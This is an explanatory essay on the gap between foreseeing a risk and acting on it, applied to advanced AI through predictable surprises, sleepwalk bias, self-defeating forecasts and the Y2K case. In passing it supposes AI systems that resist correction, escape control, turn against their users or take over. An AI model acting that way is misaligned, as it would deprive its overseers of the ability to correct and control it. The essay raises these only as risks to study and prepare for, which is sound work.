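# Preparing for advanced AI risks before they arrive: the gap between foreseeing a risk and acting on it

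## What separates foreseeing a risk from acting on it

Governments and companies often recognise a danger years before they act on it, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent case. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023)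 described. The European Union gave its AI Act final approval in May 2024, but the Council of the EU (2024) announced that most of the law would apply only two years after it entered into force.

The statement concerned extinction, but the worries about advanced AI are wider. Criminals, terrorists or states could use AI to create biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. People could lose control of AI systems that act on their own. AI could also disrupt society without an attack or accident, for example by automating most jobs. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, names all these risks and argues that governments that do nothing now may later have to act in a rush, without the infrastructure or mutual trust that a joint response needs.

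### Five steps from foresight to action

Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman study why organisations fail to avert disasters they could have foreseen. They divide the path to action into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation, according to West's summary in *Best In Brief* of their Harvard Business Review article. For AI, it is useful to split recognition into noticing the signs of a danger and believing them, and mobilisation into choosing a measure and carrying it out. Failure at any one of these five steps is enough to leave people exposed.

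1. Someone has to detect the danger. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student let loose by accident, halted about a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), no agency was watching for such an event, because nobody had thought it plausible.
2. People with authority have to believe it. Early signs of Covid-19 reached governments at the start of 2020 and several important ones hesitated, partly because they were unsure how the virus spread and partly, in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's account, because they failed to see that it had already crossed a threshold.
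3. They have to give it priority over other business. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, drew up a code of conduct that advised AI developers to test for biological threats. Its 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Kraus traces the change to a new US administration, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success, and little of that is evidence that the risks had shrunk.
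4. Someone has to decide on a measure. Most scientists agreed by 2018 that nobody should yet make heritable changes to human genes, but no binding rule stood behind the agreement. A Chinese scientist then announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and China made the act a crime only afterwards.
5. Someone has to carry the measure out and keep it going. The US order of October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, and the order that he signed in June 2026 asks developers to submit new models for review voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

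The one-sentence 2023 statement expressed a belief and a priority but named no measure, deadline or body that ought to act, which is probably part of why so many people could sign it. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to open up discussion of risks that people found difficult to raise. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went further in the press release and said that it was not too early to set up institutions, but the signatories had not put their names to that remark.

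### Predictions, warnings and three kinds of action

A warning describes what will happen unless someone acts, as when an engineer says that a dam will burst by spring unless its owner repairs it. A prediction describes what will happen all things considered, including how people will react. To predict whether the dam will burst, the engineer has to assess how likely the owner is to repair it as well as the condition of the concrete. Forecasters who habitually underestimate the owner's readiness to make repairs have what Stefan Schubert in 2016 called sleepwalk bias. If the owner repairs the dam and it holds, a prediction that it would burst was wrong, but the warning may still have been entirely right.

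Intelligence agencies use the word "warning" in a sense that requires more of the person giving it. Proctor (2024), in a monograph on the theory of warning, treats it as communication that both prompts and enables an informed response. The extinction statement only partly meets that standard, since it may have prompted people to respond but did little to help them do so.

The actions that a warning calls for also fall into three kinds. Prevention lowers the chance that the harm happens. For example, under the 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023), officials had to write a framework encouraging sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, so that nobody could use AI's help to order the parts of a dangerous pathogen unnoticed. Preparedness means building in advance what people will need when harm occurs. The US Defense Department's research agency set up the first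 Computer Emergency Response Team after the Morris worm, to prepare for the next one. Response is what people do once the harm is under way, such as cutting infected machines off from a network.

Which of these deserves the most money depends on the harm. Istari's *Predictable Surprises*, a cybersecurity company's digest of the Harvard Business Review article, advises firms to treat attacks as inevitable and shift their attention from prevention to readiness. That is sensible for a loss the firm will survive, perhaps many times. It is poor advice for a harm from which nobody recovers, because a plan for the aftermath is useless and nearly all of the protection has to come from prevention.

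### Predictable surprises and the warning-response problem

Watkins and Bazerman use the term "predictable surprise" for disasters that follow from a failure to act on what people know. Bazerman (2006), in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, defines it as an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already had all the information they needed to foresee it and its consequences. He counts the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example. The US government knew that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, that hijackers had tried in 1994 to fly an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and that plotters had planned in 1995 to hijack eleven US airliners and to crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. Official reports had described lax screening, minimal training and low wages at US airport checkpoints. Nobody knew that the attackers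 would take four planes or which buildings they would choose, but in Bazerman's view airport security needed fixing regardless of those details.

He expects many readers to doubt this, with some reason. The relevant facts are easy to pick out after a disaster has shown which ones mattered, and the list leaves out all the other threats that looked as serious at the time and came to nothing. The definition also requires that the leaders knew, but one of the causes in Istari's digest is that different people in an organisation hold different parts of the information and nobody holds all of it. In such a case the leaders did not know in any useful sense, even though the organisation had the information.

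AI fits the definition better than airport security did in that leaders clearly knew of the concern, since the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems said publicly that extinction was a risk. The fit is weaker in that they were judging systems that did not exist yet, while the officials responsible for airport security had evidence from actual hijackings.

Most people, asked why leaders do not act, name a single cause. Bazerman thinks this is a mistake, because cognitive, organisational and political barriers operate together and removing one leaves the rest in place. The cognitive ones line up fairly well with the five steps:

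- Unrealistic optimism gets in the way of belief.
- Heavy discounting of the future gets in the way of priority. People often prefer $20,000 today to $24,000 in a year, although a return of 20 percent would be very good.
- A reluctance to cause harm by one's own act gets in the way of deciding. Ritov and Baron asked people in 1990 about vaccinating children against a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000, with a vaccine whose side effects would kill fewer. Many refused to accept even one death from the vaccine.
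- Self-serving ideas of fairness get in the way when several parties have to decide together. In the Kyoto negotiations on climate change, rich and developing countries each found it fair that the other side should carry more of the burden.

Scholars of war described the same gap earlier. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) discusses attempts to stop disputes before they turn violent. Specialists agree that preventive action has no chance without early warning of a developing crisis, but the warning can arrive without action following, which George and Holl call the warning-response problem. For example, the CIA foresaw the war in Bosnia, and General Roméo Dallaire, the United Nations commander in Rwanda, warned of mass killing there before the genocide of 1994. Much of the work on early warning had assumed that more accurate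 forecasts would lead to faster action. Forecasts did become more accurate, but forecasters still complained that decision makers hardly used them.

Analysts separate failures of intelligence from failures of policy response, a distinction Paul Stares explained in a talk for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* counts Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine among the failures of response. US agencies got the plan and the timing right, published much of what they knew, and sent the director of the CIA to Moscow, but the policy response still did not match the warning. Nobody knows whether a stronger response would have stopped the invasion, but the case does show that an accurate, public warning was not enough.

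### What the gap is not

Sometimes people fail to act on a risk simply because nobody has the information to foresee it. The Morris worm was close to such a case. It makes little sense to blame officials for ignoring a danger that no one had described to them, and the remedy in these cases is better monitoring.

Another explanation is honest disagreement about the danger. Leaders from Meta, one of the largest AI developers, did not sign the 2023 statement. Even experts who share a worry can mean different things by it. TechTarget reported on a survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if AI stays on its current trajectory. The survey defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses, or comparable harm. One severe hurricane can cause $100 billion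 in losses, so a reader could accept every number in the survey and still think extinction very unlikely.

Honest doubt can be hard to tell from an excuse. Bazerman noticed that opponents of climate policy moved from denying the problem, to denying responsibility for it, to saying that the remedy cost too much, and recommended inaction each time. When people's reasons keep changing but their conclusion doesn't, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on those reasons. This is only a rough test, since the last objection may be a good one even if the earlier ones were bad. A better sign of honest doubt is that the doubter can say what evidence would settle the matter.

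A government may also accept that the danger is real and wait on purpose, because acting has downsides and it expects better evidence. It should be able to say what evidence it is waiting for, and should have checked that there will still be time to act when that evidence arrives.

### The response window and the response lag

The response window runs from when people widely recognise a danger until nobody can avert it. The response lag is the time an actor needs, after recognising the danger, to choose a measure and carry it out. Action can succeed only if the window is longer than the lag, and it may still fail if the measure is the wrong one. For an actor who recognises the danger later than everyone else, the window is shorter by that delay.

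Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council of the EU approved it 37 months later. Most of the law was not due to apply for another two years, more than five years after the proposal.

Suppose a law takes effect 24 months after legislators take up the issue, and the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. That allows six doublings, a 64-fold increase. If the best systems could handle a one-hour task at the start, they can handle a 64-hour task, or about eight working days, when the law takes effect. Shortening the delay to 12 months would reduce the increase to 8-fold, and so would lengthening the doubling time to eight months.

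How much harm an AI system can do depends on its capability, who can use it, what safeguards its developer has built in, and how much defenders have improved with the help of the same technology. The 64-fold increase in how long systems can work therefore doesn't imply a 64-fold increase in danger. Danger might barely change over those two years, or it might jump when systems pass a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon.

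The arithmetic does show that by the time a law takes effect, AI systems can be quite unlike the ones its drafters had in mind. The 2023 US executive order made some allowance for this by letting an official revise its reporting thresholds, which can be done much faster than a legislature can pass a new law. Its reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, but these figures held only until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains.

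The window for acting on a risk is harder to estimate than the lag before people act, and it differs from one AI risk to another. Defenders get another chance after most cyberattacks, but people might not get one after losing control of an AI system that could resist correction. Anyone can work out the usual lag from the dates of past laws, but there is no comparable record for estimating how long the window for such a system would stay open.

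## Sleepwalk bias: the error of assuming that nobody will react

Anyone who forecasts an AI catastrophe has to guess what people will do once they see it coming. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a short post on the internet forum LessWrong, Stefan Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do. His examples were Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and scarce resources, and the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. He thought that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, but people prevented it through determination and ingenuity.

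Schubert used "sleepwalk bias" to mean forecasters' mistake of expecting other people to sleepwalk into disaster more often than those people really do. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that a government would ignore a plain danger may well have this bias. The name is easy to misread as a tendency of societies to sleepwalk into disaster, but a government that does ignore a plain danger is sleepwalking and does not have sleepwalk bias.

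Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10 percent chance if people do. If *a* is the probability that they act, the right forecast is 0.6(1 − *a*) + 0.1*a*, which simplifies to 0.6 − 0.5*a*. A forecaster who puts *a* at 0.2 will forecast a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the true value of *a* is 0.8, the right forecast is 20 percent. This forecaster judged the danger correctly but underestimated how likely people were to act. Another forecaster might also say 50 percent when the right answer is 20 because they overestimated the risk if nobody acts. That error is different from sleepwalk bias, but the two are hard to tell apart afterwards.

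### Two causes and a modest conclusion

One of the two main causes Schubert suggested is that extrapolating a trend takes much less thought than working out how people's reactions will change it. A forecaster can project the world's oil use against its known reserves with two lines on a graph, but including the reaction means thinking about prices, exploration, substitutes and politics.

The other cause is that people don't clearly separate predictions from warnings. Someone says there will be a disaster, partly meaning that there will be one unless somebody acts. The claim may be reasonable as a warning, but it is too pessimistic as a prediction.

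Schubert also saw why a person might prefer to predict disaster rather than say what would happen if nobody tried to avert it. Everybody knows that there will be some effort, so the second statement describes a world that nobody expects to live in. A high probability of disaster all things considered is more alarming, and someone who wants action has a motive to announce one. If forecasters exaggerate on purpose, their private beliefs may be accurate, and readers should discount what they publish without concluding that they misjudge how people will react. Schubert argues from examples in his post and does not measure how much each cause contributes.

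He concluded only that if the people who study existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) share the bias, that is a reason to worry somewhat less, though other reasons could outweigh it. He did not claim to know that they share it, since they had thought about these questions a great deal and might have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. He also thought it would be dangerous to reduce efforts in response to this argument, because the stakes were enormous and few people were working on the problem. Optimistic predictions can turn out wrong because they lead people to relax.

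### Forecasts that change the outcome

Social scientists had worried about this for decades before Schubert wrote. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can negate itself (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, starts the later debate with the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies. In a bank run, for instance, depositors who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A self-defeating prediction instead leads people who believe it to prevent what it describes.

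The disaster in the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10 percent chance if people do. If the public acts only when the published forecast is at least 50 percent, any forecast that high lowers the chance to 10 percent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60 percent. No published forecast can be right, even if the forecaster knows everything about the danger and the public.

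In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed that, under fairly general conditions, a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. They modelled the market for a commodity whose price depends on what suppliers expect, and therefore on the published price forecast. Palacio-Vera writes the model as p = R(P), where P is the forecast, p is the actual price, and R describes how people's reactions to the forecast affect the price. A forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which makes P a fixed point of R. Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem from topology to prove that a fixed point exists if R is continuous and bounded. Herbert Simon used the same theorem that year to study how opinion polls affect elections.

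When the forecast is a single probability, the proof is short. R(P) always lies between 0 and 1, so R(P) − P is at least zero when P = 0 and at most zero when P = 1. If R has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1, and that forecast is right.

In the threshold example, R jumps from 0.6 to 0.1 when the forecast reaches 0.5, so no forecast matches the risk that results from publishing it. If the chance that people act instead rises steadily with the published forecast *q*, and is equal to it, the risk is 0.6 − 0.5*q*. This equals *q* when *q* = 0.4. A published forecast of 40 percent is then accurate, because it leads to a 40 percent chance of action, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster.

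A large public probably reacts more gradually as the forecast risk rises, because different people become alarmed at different probabilities. The reaction is still abrupt if it depends on a single minister who will order an evacuation at 50 percent but not at 49.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know R, which includes how much the public believes the forecaster, and that each degree of belief has its own fixed point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

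Perdomo gets around the jump by letting the forecaster choose the published number partly at random and learn from the results. He proves that the forecasts can then match the outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. In the threshold example, a forecaster facing many similar threats could publish 49.9 percent four times out of five and 50 percent the fifth time. The true risk would be 60 percent on four occasions and 10 percent on the fifth, which averages 50 percent. Anyone who treats 49.9 and 50 as the same number would find these forecasts accurate, but the forecasts would not help them tell the riskier occasions from the safer ones. A forecaster who published 50 percent every time would be wrong every time, but would reduce the risk to 10 percent each time. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass demanding tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation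 in outcomes.

Paying forecasters for accuracy does not solve the problem either, as the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast earns the best expected score if the forecast does not affect the outcome. One such rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting disaster as 1 and no disaster as 0. In the smooth example, the expected penalty is 0.6 − 1.7*q* + 2*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 0.425. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing 42.5 percent, despite believing that the true chance will then be 38.75 percent. Overstating the danger a little makes the disaster less likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict. So a forecaster with no wish to frighten anyone could still have a small incentive to exaggerate.

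How people respond to one another also affects whether a gloomy forecast defeats itself. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Hermits who hear that nobody is dealing with a danger will act, while trackers will not. Among trackers, a forecast that nobody will react could therefore come true because people believed it.

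*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that cites Schubert, recommends the simplest remedy, which is to publish the risk both with and without action. A forecast of 60 percent without action and 10 percent with it stays correct whatever the public does next. Readers still have to estimate *a*, but they can see that the estimate is needed.

### The year 2000 bug

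The year 2000 bug (Y2K) is the best documented of Schubert's examples. Early programmers had saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might take "00" for 1900. By the late 1990s, many people expected failures in payrolls, power stations, lifts and air traffic control, all at midnight on 31 December 1999.

People made different kinds of claims about the Y2K bug. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, said just after the date change that the world as we knew it would have ended if preparations had stopped two years earlier. That is a warning in the strict sense. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni instead predicted a recession in 2000 as bad as that of 1974, according to The Irish Times' *Few symptoms of doom but it's too early for the all-clear*. The US Department of Commerce also made predictions beforehand, but it took the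 repairs into account. It judged that energy, finance, telecommunications and transport were the best prepared, and that the remaining faults would mostly affect individual businesses, which could fix them fairly easily. The department was right, so the information needed for a good forecast was available at the time.

The reaction to Y2K was very large. According to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999), Koskinen estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion and the rest of the world another $100 billion. The Irish Times reported higher worldwide figures from two analyst firms, $280 billion from IDC and $300 billion to $600 billion from Gartner. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* put British spending at about £20 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, listed failures that still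 occurred, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, a degraded spy satellite and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The committee knew of hundreds of faults but no serious disruption.

The evidence so far looks like strong support for Schubert, but Koskinen's claim was about what would have happened without the work. The closest test of that claim is what happened in countries that did little. Quiggin (2005) relies heavily on this comparison in *The Y2K scare*. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Those countries had hardly any trouble, and neither did small businesses and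 schools that had made no repairs. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the others if they failed.

Defenders of the spending have several answers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe relied less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate committee thought that observers had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999, when latecomers could use what the leaders had learned. Many turned their computers' clocks back. Computer Weekly reported that the £1.6 million often quoted as the Italian government's total spending covered only the coordinating office's running costs. According to *Rankin On Thursday*, the Gambia, which had spent little, did have major problems on the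 night. Some people probably hid their failures too. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about theirs, as Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reported.

Quiggin replied to some of these points. He noted that Italy is a rich country full of computers, and argued that old systems like those in less advanced countries should have failed most. He also argued that if experts really had to check every device, countries could not have relied on lessons from others. The committee's own evidence supports him on one point. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips (the small processors inside machines such as lifts) would fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 indicated a rate of 0.001 percent. The earlier figure was at least 2,000 times too high because experts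 had misjudged the chips themselves rather than how people would react.

Forecasters of the Year 2000 problem seem to have both underestimated late repairs and overestimated the danger of the bug. In February 1999, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* warned that the biggest impact might come abroad, because preparations there lagged behind. This was sleepwalk bias if late repairs explain much of why so little went wrong, but simply a bad estimate of the danger if the bug was mostly harmless. Quiggin's argument that it was mostly harmless is convincing for embedded chips and small firms, but less so for the large systems of banks and governments, where nobody has a clean comparison. Quiggin says that neither the Australian nor the American government seriously evaluated the repair work afterwards, so it is hard to say how much of the good result was due to it. The difficulty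 of telling successful prevention from a false alarm is also one reason why governments put off prevention.

His explanation for the overspending is a useful correction for forecasters who assume that nobody will react. Managers risked blame and a lawsuit if they skipped repairs and something broke, but almost nothing if they ordered too many. People with such incentives can overreact. They did not react early, however. Computer specialists had discussed the problem since the 1980s, but by the time politicians took it up in the late 1990s, a full repair could no longer be done cheaply.

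### Malthus and slow-moving disasters

One reader of Schubert's post linked it to a stronger claim by Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist. Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters" holds that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow disaster it can see coming. In his first example, as he tells it, Thomas Malthus predicted that a growing population would run out of food, and better farming proved him wrong. His other examples are nuclear war, the end of oil and the US government's debt.

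Another reader objected that Malthus said food would run out *if* population grew without limit, which did not have to happen and has not happened. On that reading he gave a warning, and the absence of a world famine does not refute it. Even if Adams reads Malthus correctly, the example fits sleepwalk bias poorly, because the bias concerns what people do to avert a disaster they can see. Most farmers who bought better seed or fertiliser wanted a larger harvest to sell, and would have wanted one if nobody had heard of Malthus. A forecaster who overlooks such improvements underestimates innovation, which is a related but broader mistake.

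Commenters also criticized the rest of Adams's list. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, and one reader doubted that this counted as foreseeing and avoiding a disaster. Another pointed out that Adams had treated a shrinking deficit as a shrinking debt, and asked how many of the disasters he listed had really been coming.

Schubert's claim is narrower than Adams's law, which is about what happens all things considered. He argues only that one bias makes forecasts too gloomy, perhaps especially forecasts of slow disasters. He allows that other considerations might be stronger, in which case people could on balance be too optimistic about existential risk.

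### 1914, the Titanic and 2008

The sharpest criticism came from a reader who listed cases of what he called "anti-sleepwalk bias". In the summer of 1914, Europe's diplomats had more than a month to prevent a war and failed. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while it was still fighting Britain, although its generals had resolved never again to fight on two fronts. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but its crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before 2008, traders assumed that the monetary authorities had learned how to prevent recessions, so they could take whatever risks they liked.

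Schubert asked whether these were examples of people sleepwalking or of forecasters wrongly expecting people to act. Only the second would be a bias in the opposite direction. He said he had never denied that people sleepwalk; he had claimed that, on average, people think it happens more often than it does.

That is a fair reply, but it also weakens Schubert's own examples, because a few averted disasters can't establish a claim about averages any more than a few disasters can refute it. The reply also gives too little attention to the 2008 case. As the reader describes them, the traders were too optimistic about how the authorities would react, and their optimism encouraged the recklessness that helped to make their prediction false. Schubert himself had warned about this kind of self-defeating optimism.

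### When people do sleepwalk

In response to the comments, Schubert added a passage on 24 April 2016 listing five conditions under which sleepwalking is more likely. The first three concern whether people notice the danger in time, and the last two whether they can do anything about it.

A catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react. Officials who already hold the necessary powers can act faster than a legislature, and so can a company that decides to switch off its own system. The time available also depends on the risk. Mass unemployment would probably build up over years, whereas a loss of control over an AI system might happen faster.

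People are also more likely to sleepwalk when it is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or when those who could act cannot easily observe it. Schubert's examples were the financial crisis and, "possibly", artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Unlike the year 2000 bug, an AI catastrophe has no known date, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

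People, particularly voters, can see a danger and still put more immediate concerns first. Schubert's example of this third condition was climate change. Ten years later, in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) described climate change as the risk that society does take seriously, citing an intergovernmental science panel, the Paris Agreement and mandatory financial disclosures, and complained that society barely takes AI seriously. By his account, people spent forty years building the climate response and it is still not enough; there may be less time to prepare for AI.

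The fourth condition is conflict or free-riding. Schubert's example of conflict is the First World War, and his example of free-riding is climate change. AI has both problems. A country or company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and may lose its lead, while everyone shares the benefit. Kraus cited geopolitical competition as one reason for the G7's retreat from AI safety.

Finally, the problem may be technically harder than people first thought. Programmers in 1999 knew how to repair two-digit dates and only had to find them all in time. Nobody has a proven method for ensuring that an AI system more capable than its overseers keeps doing what they intend. People could recognise the danger, agree to act, spend heavily and still fail. In the arithmetic above, this condition raises the 10 percent risk that remains after people act, but doesn't change the chance that they act.

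The year 2000 bug met almost none of these conditions by 1998. The deadline was public, jurors and voters could understand the fault, and each firm gained by repairing its own machines. Even if Schubert is right about forecasts in general, the bug is therefore a poor guide to AI, which meets several of the conditions at least in part. He suspected that people expect about the same amount of sleepwalking in every case, although the real amount varies widely. If so, forecasters would be too gloomy about problems like the year 2000 bug and could be too hopeful about problems like war in 1914. An average of past scares cannot replace the careful modelling of likely reactions that he advised for each existential risk.

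### Nobody has scored a fair sample

The main weakness of the case for sleepwalk bias is that its evidence consists of remembered examples. A reader made this point in the comments and suggested testing whether the bias exists by gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out. The reader admitted that this would be hard, and could think of both disasters that people had averted and disasters that had happened despite warnings.

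In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate-related apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a notice about the study. We can't tell from this record why the forecasts failed. People may have acted to prevent the disasters, or the forecasters may have exaggerated the danger or set the date too early. Rode and Fischbeck also note that people observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail.

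They also found that forecasts which mention uncertainty get less attention online, and that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than other people do. A collection of famous warnings will therefore contain a disproportionate share of overconfident ones. Forecasters may seem too gloomy partly because people are more likely to repeat forecasts that leave out uncertainty.

A better test would start from warnings recorded at the time, including obscure ones and ones that came true, such as the US agencies' warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. For each warning, the researcher would need to know how the forecaster expected people to react and how they did react. Most forecasters never write down the reaction they expect, but conditional forecasts can reveal it. If a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 60 percent without action, 10 percent with action and 50 percent overall,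 the forecaster must think action has a 20 percent chance of happening. Researchers can later check whether such estimates run too low. Nobody appears to have run such a test for a broad set of dangers.

People have kept using the term anyway, mostly in arguments about AI. Posts on the same forums linked to Schubert's post between 2017 and 2024, mostly in 2023, when Matthew Barnett linked to it in an essay on how society will respond to AI risk. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses the idea to explain why people who have all thought hard about AI can publish such different probabilities of disaster. Only some of them assume that companies will invest heavily in safety or that governments will regulate strictly. Two forecasters might agree that the chance of disaster is 60 percent without action and 10 percent with it. If one thinks action is 90 percent likely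 and the other thinks it is 10 percent likely, they will publish forecasts of 15 percent and 55 percent. They would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they only disagree about how likely people are to act.

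## The dispute over whether society will react to AI risk in time

Stories about an AI catastrophe often rest on the unstated assumption that society will overlook the danger until it is too late or do little about it. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity and argued that events had shown it to be false. Forecasters who wrongly make this assumption have sleepwalk bias. Barnett posted his essay two days after President Biden signed the October 2023 executive order on AI. He expected AI rules to become stricter and broader as the systems became more capable.

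Anyone who relies on society to react in time has to accept four premises:

1. The danger shows before it is irreversible.
2. People believe what they see.
3. Their belief leads to action.
4. The action is adequate and comes in time.

Barnett did not set out his case in this form, but each of his reasons supports one of the premises. If someone gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, the result is 81 percent, so fairly small disagreements about the premises can lead to a large one about the outcome. The calculation is a little unfair to optimists, because people who ignore one sign of danger may react to the next, and because almost any forecast looks improbable when split into enough steps.

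In the earlier example, action lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 10 percent. The first three premises determine how likely people are to act, and the fourth determines whether acting lowers the risk that much.

### Gradual progress or a brain in a box

Barnett expects AI's abilities to grow continuously and noticeably over years, which would give people time to learn the risks of particular models and to demonstrate and study their failures. He contrasted this with a scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. In his scenario, a small team in a basement uses some deep insights to build an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours. Society does not regulate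 the project because there is nothing to notice. Barnett considers this scenario very unlikely if taken literally. He is surely right about the small team in a basement, since the most capable systems now come from large companies that sell them to the public.

There is a better argument from history that the surprise will come late. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalled that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know less than Wright or Fermi did and are even less likely to foresee such a breakthrough, as when most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about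 Hiroshima.

These examples show that people misjudge when an invention will arrive, not that they fail to notice its danger. The atomic bomb was also a military secret, whereas AI companies advertise what their systems can do. But a company can use its best model internally before anyone outside knows about it, so the public may only be seeing an older, weaker one.

Some researchers who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously think that human-level AI could warn society about superhuman AI. If systems about as good as people at most skilled work exist for several years before far more capable ones do, everyone, and especially employees of AI companies, will be able to see that something enormous is happening. Researchers could study when these systems turn against their users and also use them for safety work. Games offer some evidence that there could be such an interval. By one rough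 estimate, computers took forty years to go from human-like chess to playing far better than any human, and about eight years to go from playing Go at all to reaching that level. One critic of MIRI thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

Pessimists have answered with a story about a city that raises a dragon. The citizens can practise on the dragon while it is small, but once it is strong enough to burn down the city, whatever they learned has to work the first time. In the story it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature. That seems too strong, since people can learn more in a decade than in a day. But pessimists can accept that the danger will show early and still object to the fourth premise, because they deny that seeing it early will be enough.

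### Smoke in the waiting room

People may also see a danger and explain it away. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is mostly about this, and he supports it with an experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a textbook from CNM, a New Mexico community college, the experimenters released white smoke through a wall vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror as the room filled.

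Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Only one reported it, and the other nine stayed for the full six minutes. *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the experimenters' account of how the nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working on their questionnaires. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three students with no actors, and in five of those groups nobody reported the smoke.

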